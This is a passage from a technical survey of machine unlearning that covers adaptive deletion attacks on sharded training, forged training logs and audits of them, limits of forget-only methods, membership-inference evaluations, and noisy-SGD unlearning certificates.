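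Their counterexample has three shards and a dataset that contains every record twice. Each model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in its own shard and a blank answer for all others. The vote is correct when the two copies of a record are in different shards, which happens with probability 2/3. If everyone whose record the vote gets right then asks for deletion, only records whose two copies share a shard remain. Each of these gets one correct vote and two blanks, so the ensemble is wrong on all the remaining records. Full retraining would divide the data afresh and again get about two thirds right. If 1,000 distinct records remain, the probability that retraining would get all of them wrong is (1/3)^1000.

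Gupta and colleagues also ran a more realistic version on three image collections, with access to the individual models. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model gave its label the highest probability, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards then tended to be less accurate than the others. After full retraining, either half would have been equally likely to do worse.

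The attack works because the models reveal how SISA divided the data. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for fixed requests extends to requests that react to the model if everything the company publishes is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices. For SISA, this means that redrawing the random choices for one shard should hardly change the published predictions, though the predictions don't have to hide individual training records. Requests based on these predictions then also reveal little about the random choices, so the division of the data is still almost as unpredictable as a fresh one when the next request arrives.

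In practice, this means adding noise to the vote, and every prediction uses up some of the privacy budget. Once the budget runs out, the company has to retrain everything. With a total budget of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, and ε = 0.01 per prediction, the formula from Gupta and colleagues allows 27 predictions. They concede that their theorem gives no useful parameters in most realistic settings. Much weaker noise during training defeated their own attack with a modest loss of accuracy, though a better attack might still succeed.

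Methods that draw all their noise after the request don't need that repair, because an earlier model cannot reveal noise that has not been drawn yet. These methods include the one by Sekhari and colleagues and the version of Descent-to-Delete that continues from noiseless weights. Gupta and colleagues also count the Newton method of Guo and colleagues among them, but that method draws its random tilt before training, so the argument does not apply to it.

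### When even retraining gives the record away

Chourasia and Shah found a problem that full retraining does not solve. In their example, every record is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the model is the sum of the records. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion. If it is positive, everyone with a positive record does. The first dataset shrinks to {2} and the second to {−2}, so an observer who sees only the final sum, and knows how people react, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

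The company did nothing wrong, since the final sum is exactly what retraining gives, but the information survives in which other people left. Similarly, if a model exposes one member of a minority and the other members then ask for deletion, the group's absence from the next model may reveal that the first person belonged to it.

Chourasia and Shah therefore compare the unlearned model with an output that depends neither on the deleted record nor on any request the record influenced. They measure closeness by the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that gives more weight to large probability ratios. Suppose a method meets this standard with parameter ε₁ when the requests are fixed in advance, and every release is also differentially private for the remaining records with parameter ε₂. If people have seen p earlier models before choosing their requests, the guarantee becomes

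$$\varepsilon_1 + p\,\varepsilon_2.$$

Differential privacy limits how much each published model, and therefore each reaction to it, can depend on the record. Under this standard, an attacker's detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most √(2ε). With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, this limit is 0.14 for fixed requests and 0.47 once people have reacted to ten models.

They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. If a membership test works on those records, no deletion guarantee can hold below a certain value of ε, and that value rises with the test's accuracy. When people react to published models, certified unlearning therefore has to protect everybody, which it had seemed to avoid.

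Stored information can also leak, even with fixed requests, because the definition used by Neel and colleagues limits only what each release reveals on its own. A company could secretly keep one yes-or-no fact about a deleted person and attach a coin flip to every later release. After retraining, the coin would be fair, but the company's coin lands heads 54% of the time for "yes" and 46% for "no". Each release satisfies a certificate with ε = 0.1, yet after 1,000 releases someone counting the heads could infer the fact correctly more than 99% of the time. The certificate allows this, though no sensible company would do it on purpose. Chourasia and Shah rule it out by requiring that the algorithm keep no secret state that depends on the data.

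### Forged training logs

A certificate is also worth little if the company never ran the algorithm. An auditor might ask for a training log, which lists the batch of records used in each step and the weights that resulted. The auditor can then repeat the steps to check that each batch produces the next set of weights, within a small tolerance for rounding. If no batch contains the deleted record, the model appears to have been trained without it.

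Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a company could forge such a log. The company keeps all the logged weights but replaces every batch containing the record to be forgotten with one that has nearly the same average gradient. In a model with a single weight and loss (θ − z)²/2, the average gradient is θ minus the average of the batch, so a step on the records 10 and 2 is identical to a step on 5 and 7. A company asked to forget the 10 can write 5 and 7 in the log and leave the model unchanged.

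For neural networks, Thudi and colleagues draw many random batches from the retain set and pick the one whose update is closest to the recorded step. Larger batches make this easier because two large batches from the same source have nearly the same average gradient, whichever records they contain.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor a log of this kind can prove forgetting, so an auditor has to verify which algorithm the company ran. They also call the definition behind approximate unlearning incorrect, because a company could satisfy it without changing anything. This is a fair criticism of methods that only compare one set of weights with another, but it does not refute definitions that compare distributions. Two (ε, δ)-indistinguishable distributions have to overlap, so the same weights can come from either dataset. A forged log lists one sequence of batches from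 the retain set that leads to the old weights, but ordinary retraining, which draws its batches at random, might almost never produce that sequence.

Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply, pointing out that a company could change how it samples batches until the two distributions match. But it would have to derive the new sampling rule from training runs that used the deleted record, so the rule would carry the record's influence. Retraining with the new rule would also no longer be the procedure specified in the certificate.

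The difficulty for auditors remains because they see a single log rather than a distribution. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) notes that the sampling distribution does not matter to a forger, who works from the batches used in training. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but someone still has to check that the company used the certified method.

### Whether a forged log would pass an audit

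Repeating the steps in even an accurate training log does not reproduce the recorded weights exactly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these rounding errors and compared them with the errors of forged steps. For a digit classifier with about 62,000 weights, repeating a step gave weights about 10⁻⁸ away from the recorded ones on the same type of processor and about 10⁻⁷ away on a different type.

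When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error in a forged step was at least 10,000 times the largest error in an honest step in two common number formats, and 100 times in bfloat16, a coarser one. When only one record in the batch needed replacing, the ratio varied from about 10 to nearly 100,000, and in bfloat16 some forged steps were as accurate as honest ones. Records that the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace, because their gradients were small. But a forger has to replace a record in every pass, including the early ones, when its gradient is usually still large.

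An informed auditor could therefore detect the known attacks in most cases, but choosing the tolerance is difficult. Suliman and colleagues discuss a proposal by Baluta and colleagues to allow no error, since the same seed, software and hardware can reproduce a step exactly. Baluta and colleagues proved that the existing attacks cannot pass such a test. However, an auditor may not have the original hardware. Even with settings that made each processor's results exactly repeatable, the digit classifier's steps differed by up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of processor, so an auditor using a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest company.

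Better forgeries may also exist. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues express the search for an exact forgery as a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. Few of these solutions, if any, are valid images with valid labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it, so the current evidence counts against the known attacks but not against forging in general.

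*zkUnlearner* (2025) instead has the company supply a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically shows that the company carried out a computation correctly but does not reveal the private data involved. The system includes defences against two published ways of choosing replacement records: random search, and picking the most similar record with the same label.

### The same model, but different retrained models

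An honest company may still lack the information it needs to unlearn records. Several practical methods use only the trained model and the forget set, for instance by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forgotten records. In October 2026, Radić and colleagues proved that this *forget-only* unlearning cannot always match retraining.

One of their examples is a classifier that labels every number above a cut-off as positive. Training puts the cut-off halfway between the largest negative record and the smallest positive one. The table shows two datasets from which the company has to delete one positive record at −99.

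| Negative records | Positive records | Cut-off before deletion | Cut-off after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −99, −99 | −99.5 | −99.5 |
| −100 | −99, 100 | −99.5 | 0 |

In both cases the unlearner receives the cut-off −99.5 and the record −99, so it must return the same distribution of cut-offs. But that distribution would have to be close to −99.5 for one dataset and to 0 for the other.

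The reference here is the retrained model after an empty request. Suppose an empty request moves the cut-off by more than 49 with a probability of at most 0.001. Then, with a probability of at least 0.999 in each case, the reference cut-off is within 49 of −99.5 for the first dataset and within 49 of 0 for the second. These ranges do not overlap, so for at least one dataset, the unlearner's cut-off falls outside the corresponding range at least half the time. The certificate allows this with a probability of at most 0.001e^ε + δ. For small δ, ε must be at least ln 500, or about 6.2, which is too large to offer much protection.

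Radić and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind using the Rényi divergence. For a support vector machine that must separate two classes without error, they construct datasets that give the same weights after training but weights arbitrarily far apart when the model is retrained after a deletion. If the unlearner adds a fixed amount of noise, no finite ε holds for all datasets, even when only one record is deleted.

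### How much a model would have to memorize

A model that contained a copy of its training data would avoid the problem, since the unlearner could simply retrain. Radić and colleagues calculated how much information is necessary. Consider a simpler learner that puts the cut-off at the smallest positive record. Let the records take N possible values and let n ≥ 2m, where m is the size of the largest forget set. They construct a distribution of datasets for which the model must contain at least

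$$m\Big[\log_2\frac{N}{n} - \beta\log_2\Big(\frac{N}{n} - 1\Big) - h(\beta)\Big]$$

bits of information about the data. In this bound, β is a limit on the probability that the unlearned cut-off differs from the retrained one (not the smoothness constant), and h(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β) allows for the uncertainty that such errors leave.

The proof divides the N values into n equal intervals and places one record at random in each. It then considers m possible requests, each of which would expose a different record as the new smallest positive one. To answer whichever one is made correctly, the model must contain the positions of all m records, and each position takes log₂(N/n) bits. With N/n = 1,024 and m = 100, the ordinary cut-off contains 10 bits about the dataset, while exact unlearning needs 1,000. Allowing an error probability of 0.1 lowers the requirement only to about 853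 bits. A single cut-off cannot hold that much information, so the company must also store something else.

The same difficulty arises with a strongly convex loss. In ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, suppose a category has C records labeled +1 and C labeled −1. The fitted weight for that category is 0 for any C. If the company deletes one of the +1 records, retraining with a penalty strength of 1 gives a weight of −1/(2C), which is −0.5 for C = 1 and about −0.17 for C = 3. The unlearner needs C to compute this new weight and cannot recover it from the fitted weight, but can recover it from a cached Hessian, such as the one Sekhari and colleagues store.

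Stability also avoids this problem. In the running example with a strongly convex loss, removing one record moves the exact minimum by at most 0.002, so all the possible retrained models are close together. Noise can then hide the differences even if the unlearner cannot identify the right one. The cut-off learner lacks this stability because one record can move its result across half the range of the data.

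### Forgetting a record and forgetting a fact

All these guarantees concern the influence of particular records. Someone who asks a company to forget her address may want it removed from the model entirely, whichever record it came from. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first goal untraining and the second unlearning. Untraining should produce a model that matches one retrained without the forget set, while unlearning should match one retrained without *any* record of the fact or behaviour. In practice, the two goals coincide only when the forget set contains every such record.

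A differentially private model can satisfy a deletion certificate and still reveal what the deleted record said. Suppose 200 records in a company's training data mention the same address, and the model has ε = 0.1 with δ = 0. If the company deletes one of those records, it can leave the model unchanged and still satisfy the certificate. The model may still reveal the address, because it could have learned it from the other 199. For all 200 records together, group privacy gives only ε = 20, which is loose enough for the model to reproduce the address almost perfectly. Differential privacy does not hide what many records have in common, such as the link between genes and warfarin doses.

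The two goals also need different tests. If a membership inference attack fails on the forgotten records, their individual influence may be gone, but the model can still contain information about the subject from similar records. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments by Goel and colleagues on removing corrupted training data. Methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted records failed badly when given only part of it.

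Removing a fact is also harder to define, because someone has to identify every record that expresses it. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that this may be impossible in practice. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, can come from so many different records that there may be no natural set to leave out. Without such a set, there is no meaningful retrained model to compare the result with under an (ε, δ) guarantee.

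## Since 2021: testing whether deep networks have forgotten

Most unlearning methods for deep networks come without a proof, so only experiments can show whether they work. Under the definition used for the certificates, one test is whether an attacker can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. If so, the method has not fully removed the influence of the deleted data, and the attacker's error rates give a lower bound on ε.

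### From error rates to a bound on ε

An engineer trains many models on the full dataset with different seeds, unlearns the forget set from each, and trains equally many models on the retain set alone. The attacker then labels each model "unlearned" or "retrained". Let α again be the false-positive rate, and ω the share of unlearned models that the attacker misses. Solving the two inequalities of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability for ε gives

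$$\varepsilon \ge \max\Big(\ln\frac{1 - \delta - \omega}{\alpha},\ \ln\frac{1 - \delta - \alpha}{\omega}\Big).$$

Suppose that, among 1,000 models of each kind, the attacker mistakes 50 retrained models for unlearned ones and 400 unlearned models for retrained ones. Then α = 0.05 and ω = 0.4, so the first term is ln 12, about 2.5, and the second is about 0.9. Allowing for chance in the two counts lowers the bound to about 2.2 at 95% confidence, which still refutes a claim of ε = 1.

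A failed attack cannot confirm such a claim, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate also covers every permitted dataset and forget set, while the test covers only one of each. The test is also likely to miss rare failures. An unlearning algorithm that returns the original model once in 10,000 runs may violate a certificate with δ = 0.00001, but a test with 1,000 unlearned models has a 90% chance of missing this failure.

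The test also has to use the reference named in the certificate, including any noise in it.

### Predicting the distance to the retrained model

Training thousands of models is expensive. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, looked for a cheaper measure. They wanted to predict the distance between the unlearned and the retrained weights without retraining. With one record z_t per step, they expanded SGD around its starting weights θ₀:

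$$\theta_T \approx \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ell(\theta_0; z_t) + \eta^2\sum_{t=2}^{T} H_t\sum_{s<t}\nabla\ell(\theta_0; z_s),$$

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on z_t at θ₀. In the first sum, each record makes its own contribution regardless of order. An engineer can therefore remove a record used in k passes by adding ηk∇ℓ(θ₀; z) back to the final weights, which takes a single gradient computation.

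The second sum contains the effect of each record on later steps. In the one-weight example at the start, where SGD used the records 10 and 0, adding back the first gradient gave −0.1 instead of 0, and the second sum equals this −0.1. When each batch holds one record, removing a record's share of the second sum would take about as much computation as retraining.

Thudi and colleagues instead estimate the size of the second sum by assuming that the weights move steadily from θ₀ to θ_T. If β̄ is the average over the steps of the Hessian's largest singular value, the estimate is

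$$\frac{\eta\,\bar\beta\,(T - 1)}{2}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|.$$

The printed formula has η² instead of η, but with a fixed step size this only rescales the estimate. The estimate includes the second-order effects of all the records, so it is far larger than the distance it is meant to predict. It also leaves out higher-order terms, which may not be small when ηβT is large, and in the running example ηβT is 5,000.

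The estimate is still useful for comparing training methods. In tests that varied one setting at a time, its correlation with the measured distance ranged from 0.81 to 0.998. To reduce both the estimate and the distance, Thudi and colleagues added a penalty on the standard deviation of the network's raw outputs, so that training ends closer to where it began. For a small language model that classified film reviews, one strength of this penalty cut the distance from 4.35 to 0.57, with accuracy unchanged at 92.1%. But for an image classifier, a penalty that reduced the estimate by 26% lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%, and one that reduced it by 91% lowered accuracy to 34.7%. The usual penalty on large weights, which makes convex losses stable, did not help consistently.

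A short distance does not correspond to a value of ε here, because the method adds no noise. It also does not predict the result of a membership inference attack. Across 27 training setups, the correlation between the distance and a record's membership score was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### A competition scored by ε

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted the first unlearning competition in 2023. The 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of about 2% of the training images from a ResNet-18 that predicts a person's age group from a photograph, in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

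The organizers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained networks. For every forgotten image, they recorded ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability a network assigns to the correct label. They tried many cut-offs for separating the unlearned networks from the retrained ones and used the most successful to estimate ε for that image. Some tests used two cut-offs, because an unlearning method may produce values with the right average but too little spread. An image's points halved with each rise of 0.5 in ε, and the final score also fell if the network lost accuracy.

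*Are we making progress in unlearning?* re-examined seven of the top entries with 1,024 networks of each kind and found that several beat the published methods. The entry with the best forgetting score reset the 99% of weights closest to zero and trained again on the retain set, which greatly reduced accuracy. Methods with similar accuracy on the forgotten images often had very different forgetting scores, so accuracy is a poor substitute for estimating ε.

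The estimates are better for ranking methods than for refuting a particular claim. The organizers chose each cut-off using the same networks on which they measured its success, which exaggerates ε. Using separate networks for the two steps gave somewhat better forgetting scores but the same ranking. The competition had also started all 512 runs from a single original network, which undervalued one entry. The most careful version of the analysis repeats the comparison 20 times with fresh networks, which requires training more than 40,000. No company would do this for each deletion request, so companies would need evidence that a method tested once also works on other data. On a collection of handwritten characters, only some of the top entries still beat the older methods after light tuning.

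### Attacks fitted to each record

Many papers on unlearning used a simpler test that applies one rule to all records, which can miss obvious traces. Suppose one image typically scores 1 if the model never saw it and 2 if the model has unlearned it, while another scores 5 if unseen and 4 if unlearned. No single cut-off separates the unlearned images from the unseen ones, but an attacker who knows the typical scores for each image can identify both.

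Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, measured the difference. They trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of CIFAR-10, then applied each unlearning method to each network 40 separate times, removing a different set of 200 images from one class each time. This produced 10,240 unlearned networks per method, half of which the attacker used as references. For each image, the attacker fitted one normal curve to its scores in references that had unlearned it and another to its scores in references that had never seen it. The attacker then guessed whether each remaining network had unlearned the image or never seen it, according to which curve better fitted the image's score.

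Before unlearning, both this attack and the one-rule attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the one-rule attack fell below 55%, close to guessing, while the fitted attack's advantage over guessing was still two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the methods similarly, so the one-rule attack, which takes less compute, may suffice for comparing methods even though it understates how much they leave behind.

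Unlearning also made some retained images more vulnerable to the attack. One method raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set. After its use, the attack worked better than before on nearly 70% of the retained images, probably because further training on them makes the network memorize them more. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that unlearning worsened the privacy of many retained records. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise argues for testing each record separately and choosing forget sets that are difficult to unlearn.

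### Planting records that are easy to trace

An auditor who can add records before training can make their influence easy to detect. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, added a random noise pattern ξ to some training images and kept a copy of each pattern. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original, clean image. With s for the standard deviation of the noise, the test statistic is

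$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{s\,\|g\|}.$$

If the network doesn't depend on ξ, then I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy image tends to make I positive. The effect on one image is tiny, but with 750 images even an average of 0.1 would be 2.7 standard errors above zero, so one trained network is enough for the test.

They tested eight methods on a ResNet-18 and most of them on a small version of GPT-2, allowing each method a tenth of the original training computation. A standard membership test suggested that most of the methods had removed the influence of the planted images, but the noise patterns showed that none had removed it completely.

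Other planted records harmed the network's predictions. When 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were altered to reduce overall accuracy, the network classified 69.6% of test images correctly. Ten more passes over the clean data raised this to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Gradient ascent on the altered images instead reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Further training did not reliably remove a different kind of poison, which makes the network misclassify a few chosen images.

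A person who asks for deletion has usually not planted data in the training set, and an ordinary record may leave a weaker trace than planted data. But removing poisoned data is one of the proposed uses of unlearning. *MUBox* reported better results for mislabeled images. Further training with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero worked best for these, although success varied greatly with the type of poisoning.

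### Audits of methods with and without certificates

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimated ε for whole forget sets instead of single records. In each run, they added a random half of a pool of candidate records to the training data, then had the unlearning method forget that half. An auditor who sees only the unlearned model guesses which half it was. If every unlearned model is (ε, 0)-indistinguishable from the same retrained one, then any two unlearned models are (2ε, 0)-indistinguishable from each other, which limits how well the auditor can guess.

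This design can demonstrate very large values of ε with few runs. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 records out of 100. If the auditor picked exactly the right 50 half the time, e^(2ε) would have to be at least about 10²⁹, and ε at least 33.

The table gives the lower bounds for three methods that have no valid certificate on these networks. The image tests used a pool of 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, chosen either at random or mostly from classes absent from the retain set. The text test used a small network trained on Shakespeare, with some of the characters' lines to be forgotten.

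| Method | Random images | Mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The Newton-style method's certificate is for convex losses and does not apply to these networks. The method's value of 142.5 illustrates the risk of applying a certificate to a model that breaks its assumptions.

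The large values rule out a small ε for the whole forget set, at least with δ = 0. They do not mean that each image is badly exposed, because each run forgets 2,250 images, and by the group privacy rule an ε of 0.04 per image could add up to 90. The auditor also knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, which an outsider normally would not.

For methods whose certificates do cover deep networks, the audit found bounds near zero. One of them is the method from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, which two of the three auditors helped develop. Its bound stayed near zero even at a certified ε of 100,000. This is consistent with the proofs but is a weak test of them. Because small groups of images gave the auditor no signal, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the pool into six blocks of 750, which leaves only 20 possible halves. Correct guesses in all 100 runs would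 have given a bound of only about 3.2. The values of 0 and 80 therefore come from tests with very different ranges.

Convex problems allow a closer check because the auditor can examine the weights directly. In two such tests, methods certified at ε = 5 gave measured bounds of about 1.5 and 0.3. The gap may come partly from real protection beyond the certificate and partly from the limits of the attack.

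### Which records are hardest to forget

In the analysis of the competition, some photographs had an estimated ε near the maximum for all twelve methods compared, while others were easy for most methods to forget. One likely reason is that unusual records, which models memorize most, change the weights in directions that the other records do not.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, in linear models, removing poisoned images shifted the weights much further than removing equally many random clean images. The shift was also almost perpendicular to the gradients of the clean data, so further training on the retain set barely moved the weights in that direction.

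Influence on SGD does not fully explain how hard data is to forget, however. The hardest photographs differed between the two competition entries with the best forgetting scores. In the audit, the Newton-style method did much worse on random images than on mostly separate classes, although removing whole classes should change a network more. Chance also matters. Hayes and colleagues ran the same unlearning method 100 times on one image, changing only the order of the mini-batches. Their attack usually detected the image with high confidence, but it failed in ten of the runs.

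Records also reach the level of a retrained model at different times, and those that continue past it stand out again. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this in a language model by dropping each record from the updates once its probability had fallen to its level in models trained without it. Many dropped records' probabilities kept falling because the updates for other records affected them too, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

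### Language models

For large language models, retraining even one reference model, let alone hundreds, usually takes too much compute. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that researchers rely on substitute measures that do not verify removal and vary between studies. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes membership attacks that need many reference models as unsuitable at this scale.

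Researchers can avoid retraining a whole model for each reference by unlearning only records added in fine-tuning, since they then need to repeat only the fine-tuning. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues did this with Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 planted ones, which contained random strings, private details or false answers. They then tried to remove one of these groups by further training on the rest. For private details and false answers, the fitted attack was right at least 80% of the time throughout, while a one-rule attack made forgetting look much better. Random strings were hardest to detect after two passes and then became easy to detect again. However, the reference models had seen none of the 300 planted examples, while the unlearned models still retained 200 of them, which may explain some of the difference.

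More recent work questions the common practice of treating a membership score near chance as proof of forgetting. *SMI* argues that unlearned records occupy different positions in a network's internal representation from records it has never seen, so an attack trained to separate members from non-members can miss the unlearned records.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, checked the score itself against exact retraining. They fine-tuned two language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on two sets of texts, one from scientific papers and one from books. For the papers, the retrained models had an AUC near 0.5, as expected. For the books, the AUC was as low as 0.122, so this test would have rejected a model that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted texts. This was probably because the deleted books and the comparison books were different kinds of text. For one of the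 models, drawing the comparison texts from the same pool as the deleted ones moved the AUC from 0.257 to 0.523.

Gulati and Wunder then judged three unlearning methods on the only combination of model and texts they accepted as a valid test. A method had to remove the membership signal, change the model's behaviour on the deleted texts by more than it ordinarily varies between runs, and keep the model useful. None of the settings they tried met all three conditions.

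## 2024 to 2026: forgetting by further SGD steps with noise at each step

Tests can only expose failures to forget, so deep networks need certificates that prove success. The gradient methods for convex models don't provide them. Descent-to-Delete, for example, relies on steps that bring any two runs closer together, and adds noise only after the last step. Since 2024, researchers have developed unlearning algorithms that add noise at every step. Each addition of noise hides part of the remaining difference between the runs, which helps even when the steps do not shrink that difference.

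### How later noise hides an earlier difference

The idea comes from work on private training. In *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) considered two runs that start from different weights and then make the same updates, adding fresh noise of the same size each time. If no update moves the runs further apart and nobody sees the intermediate weights, each step makes their results harder to distinguish.

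In a model with a single weight, let one run start at 0 and the other at 1. Each update multiplies the weight by c and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After K steps the centers of the two distributions are c^K apart, and the KL divergence is

$$\frac{c^{2K}}{2 \times 0.01 \times (1 + c^2 + \dots + c^{2(K-1)})}.$$

The table gives its value in nats.

| Steps K | c = 0.9 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
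|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 50 | 60.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5 | 12.3 |
| 50 | 0.00025 | 1 | 10.5 |

For c = 0.9 and 50 steps, by Pinsker's inequality, an attacker's detection rate is at most about 1 percentage point above the false-positive rate. For c = 1, the centers stay 1 apart, but the noise accumulates, and after about 200,000 steps the runs are equally hard to distinguish. For c = 1.1, the updates magnify the difference as fast as the noise grows. The divergence never falls below 10.5 nats, and an attacker can guess the starting point correctly about 99% of the time.

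Real updates are more complicated than multiplication, so the proof uses a general argument. It measures closeness by the Rényi divergence of order q > 1,

$$D_q(X\,\|\,Y) = \frac{1}{q-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Y}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_X(\theta)}{p_Y(\theta)}\Big)^q\Big],$$

where p_X and p_Y are the densities. A bound on it in both directions implies (ε, δ)-indistinguishability with ε equal to that bound plus ln(1/δ)/(q − 1). If noise of standard deviation σ has to hide a shift of length a, the divergence is qa²/(2σ²). Because this cost grows with the square of a, hiding a long shift in many small portions costs less than hiding it all at once. For two runs that start a distance Z apart, the proof assigns a portion Z/K to the noise of each step, and the total is

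$$K \cdot \frac{q(Z/K)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{qZ^2}{2K\sigma^2}.$$

This accounting still holds as long as the updates in between never increase the distance. Gradient steps on a β-smooth convex loss meet this condition if the step size η ≤ 2/β.

Feldman and colleagues applied the result to a single private pass over the data with one record per step. The bound for the first record is 1/n of the bound for the last, because n − 1 later draws of noise also help to hide it. They suggested using public records for the final steps, so that some later noise helps to hide every private record. In unlearning, the retained data play the role of the public records.

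### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, train and unlearn with the same noisy procedure. Training takes full-gradient steps with noise on all of D. When a deletion request arrives, the engineer continues from the current weights with K steps on the remaining data:

$$\theta_k = \Pi_R\big(\theta_{k-1} - \eta\nabla L_{D \setminus F}(\theta_{k-1}) + \sigma\xi_k\big).$$

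Here ξ_k is standard normal noise, as in DP-SGD, and Π_R moves the weights back into a ball of radius R if they leave it. The name refers to Langevin dynamics, a physics model of a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions push it around.

After enough steps, the distribution of the weights settles into a final form that depends on the data but not on the starting point. Training on D and training on D∖F lead to different final distributions, and the noise keeps their Rényi divergence below some ε₀. For a strongly convex loss, ε₀ is proportional to (m/n)², so it is tiny for a few deletions from a large dataset. The K unlearning steps then reduce the divergence to at most

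$$e^{-rK/q}\,\varepsilon_0,$$

where the rate r > 0 depends on the loss, the step size and the noise. Retraining approaches the same target at the same rate, but starts much farther away. The certificate compares the result with a model retrained by the same noisy procedure, without any processing afterwards. In return, the engineer also has to train the original model with noise.

In theory the guarantee also covers nonconvex losses, but the rate r then becomes too small to be useful. If the loss has two valleys, a run in the wrong one has to cross the ridge between them by noise alone, which can take an extremely long time. The proof accounts for this through the log-Sobolev constant, which is large for distributions with well-separated peaks. The general bound on that constant grows exponentially with R²/σ². With R = G = β = 1, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound guarantees that the divergence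 halves only after more than 10¹⁸⁰ steps. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose for practical use, and tested only logistic regression.

In one test, forgetting 100 images at once with ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining. The retraining runs started with each weight near 1,000, presumably far from the solution, so a better starting point might reduce the difference in steps.

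A series of deletions is harder to analyze this way. The Rényi divergence does not satisfy the ordinary triangle inequality, and the available substitute doubles the order q at every request. After ten requests, the proof needs a bound at an order about 1,000 times the original. Grouping requests avoids much of this growth. With 20 images per request, the method needed 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete to forget 100 images, but with five per request it could need more.

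### Mini-batches and a bound on the distance

The same team (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* by tracking the distance between the two runs instead of their divergence. They divide the records into fixed mini-batches of size b and use the batches in the same order in every pass. Their proof couples a run on D with a run on D′, in which another record replaces the one to be forgotten. Both runs use the same starting weights, batches and noise, and the proof bounds the largest possible distance between them.

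As in the stability proofs, the differing record adds at most 2ηG/b once per pass, and for a strongly convex loss every step multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 − ημ. Adding up the contributions of all earlier passes gives

$$Z = \frac{2\eta G}{b}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - (1 - \eta\mu)^{n/b}}.$$

In the running example, with n = 50,000, G = 1, η = μ = 0.01 and batches of 100, Z is about 0.0041. This is almost the same as the stability bound of 0.004 for ordinary SGD, because both runs add the same noise, which cancels out of the distance between them.

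Once unlearning begins, both runs use the same data, and the argument about later noise applies. After K passes, the Rényi divergence is at most

$$\frac{qZ^2}{\sigma^2}\,(1 - \eta\mu)^{2Kn/b}.$$

In the example, each pass lowers the bound by about 10%, so a hundredfold reduction takes 46 passes. Retraining from an arbitrary point in a ball of radius 1 may start at a distance of 2 instead of 0.0041, so it would need about 124 more passes. With batches of 10, each pass has ten times as many steps, so unlearning reaches the same level in about five passes. However, very small batches made the trained models less accurate in the team's experiments.

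Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a series of deletions causes little trouble. If Z_s bounds the distance from the target before unlearning request s, then

$$Z_{s+1} \le (1 - \eta\mu)^{Kn/b} Z_s + Z.$$

With batches of 10 and five passes per request, Z_s never exceeds 1.09Z, no matter how many requests arrive. Like the "perfect" version of Descent-to-Delete, the algorithm continues from its published noisy weights.

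The guarantee is much weaker if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. The updates then no longer shrink the distance, so Z grows with the number of training passes, and the divergence falls only as 1/K. If the loss is not convex, the updates can increase the distance, as in the last column of the table, and the proof no longer works.

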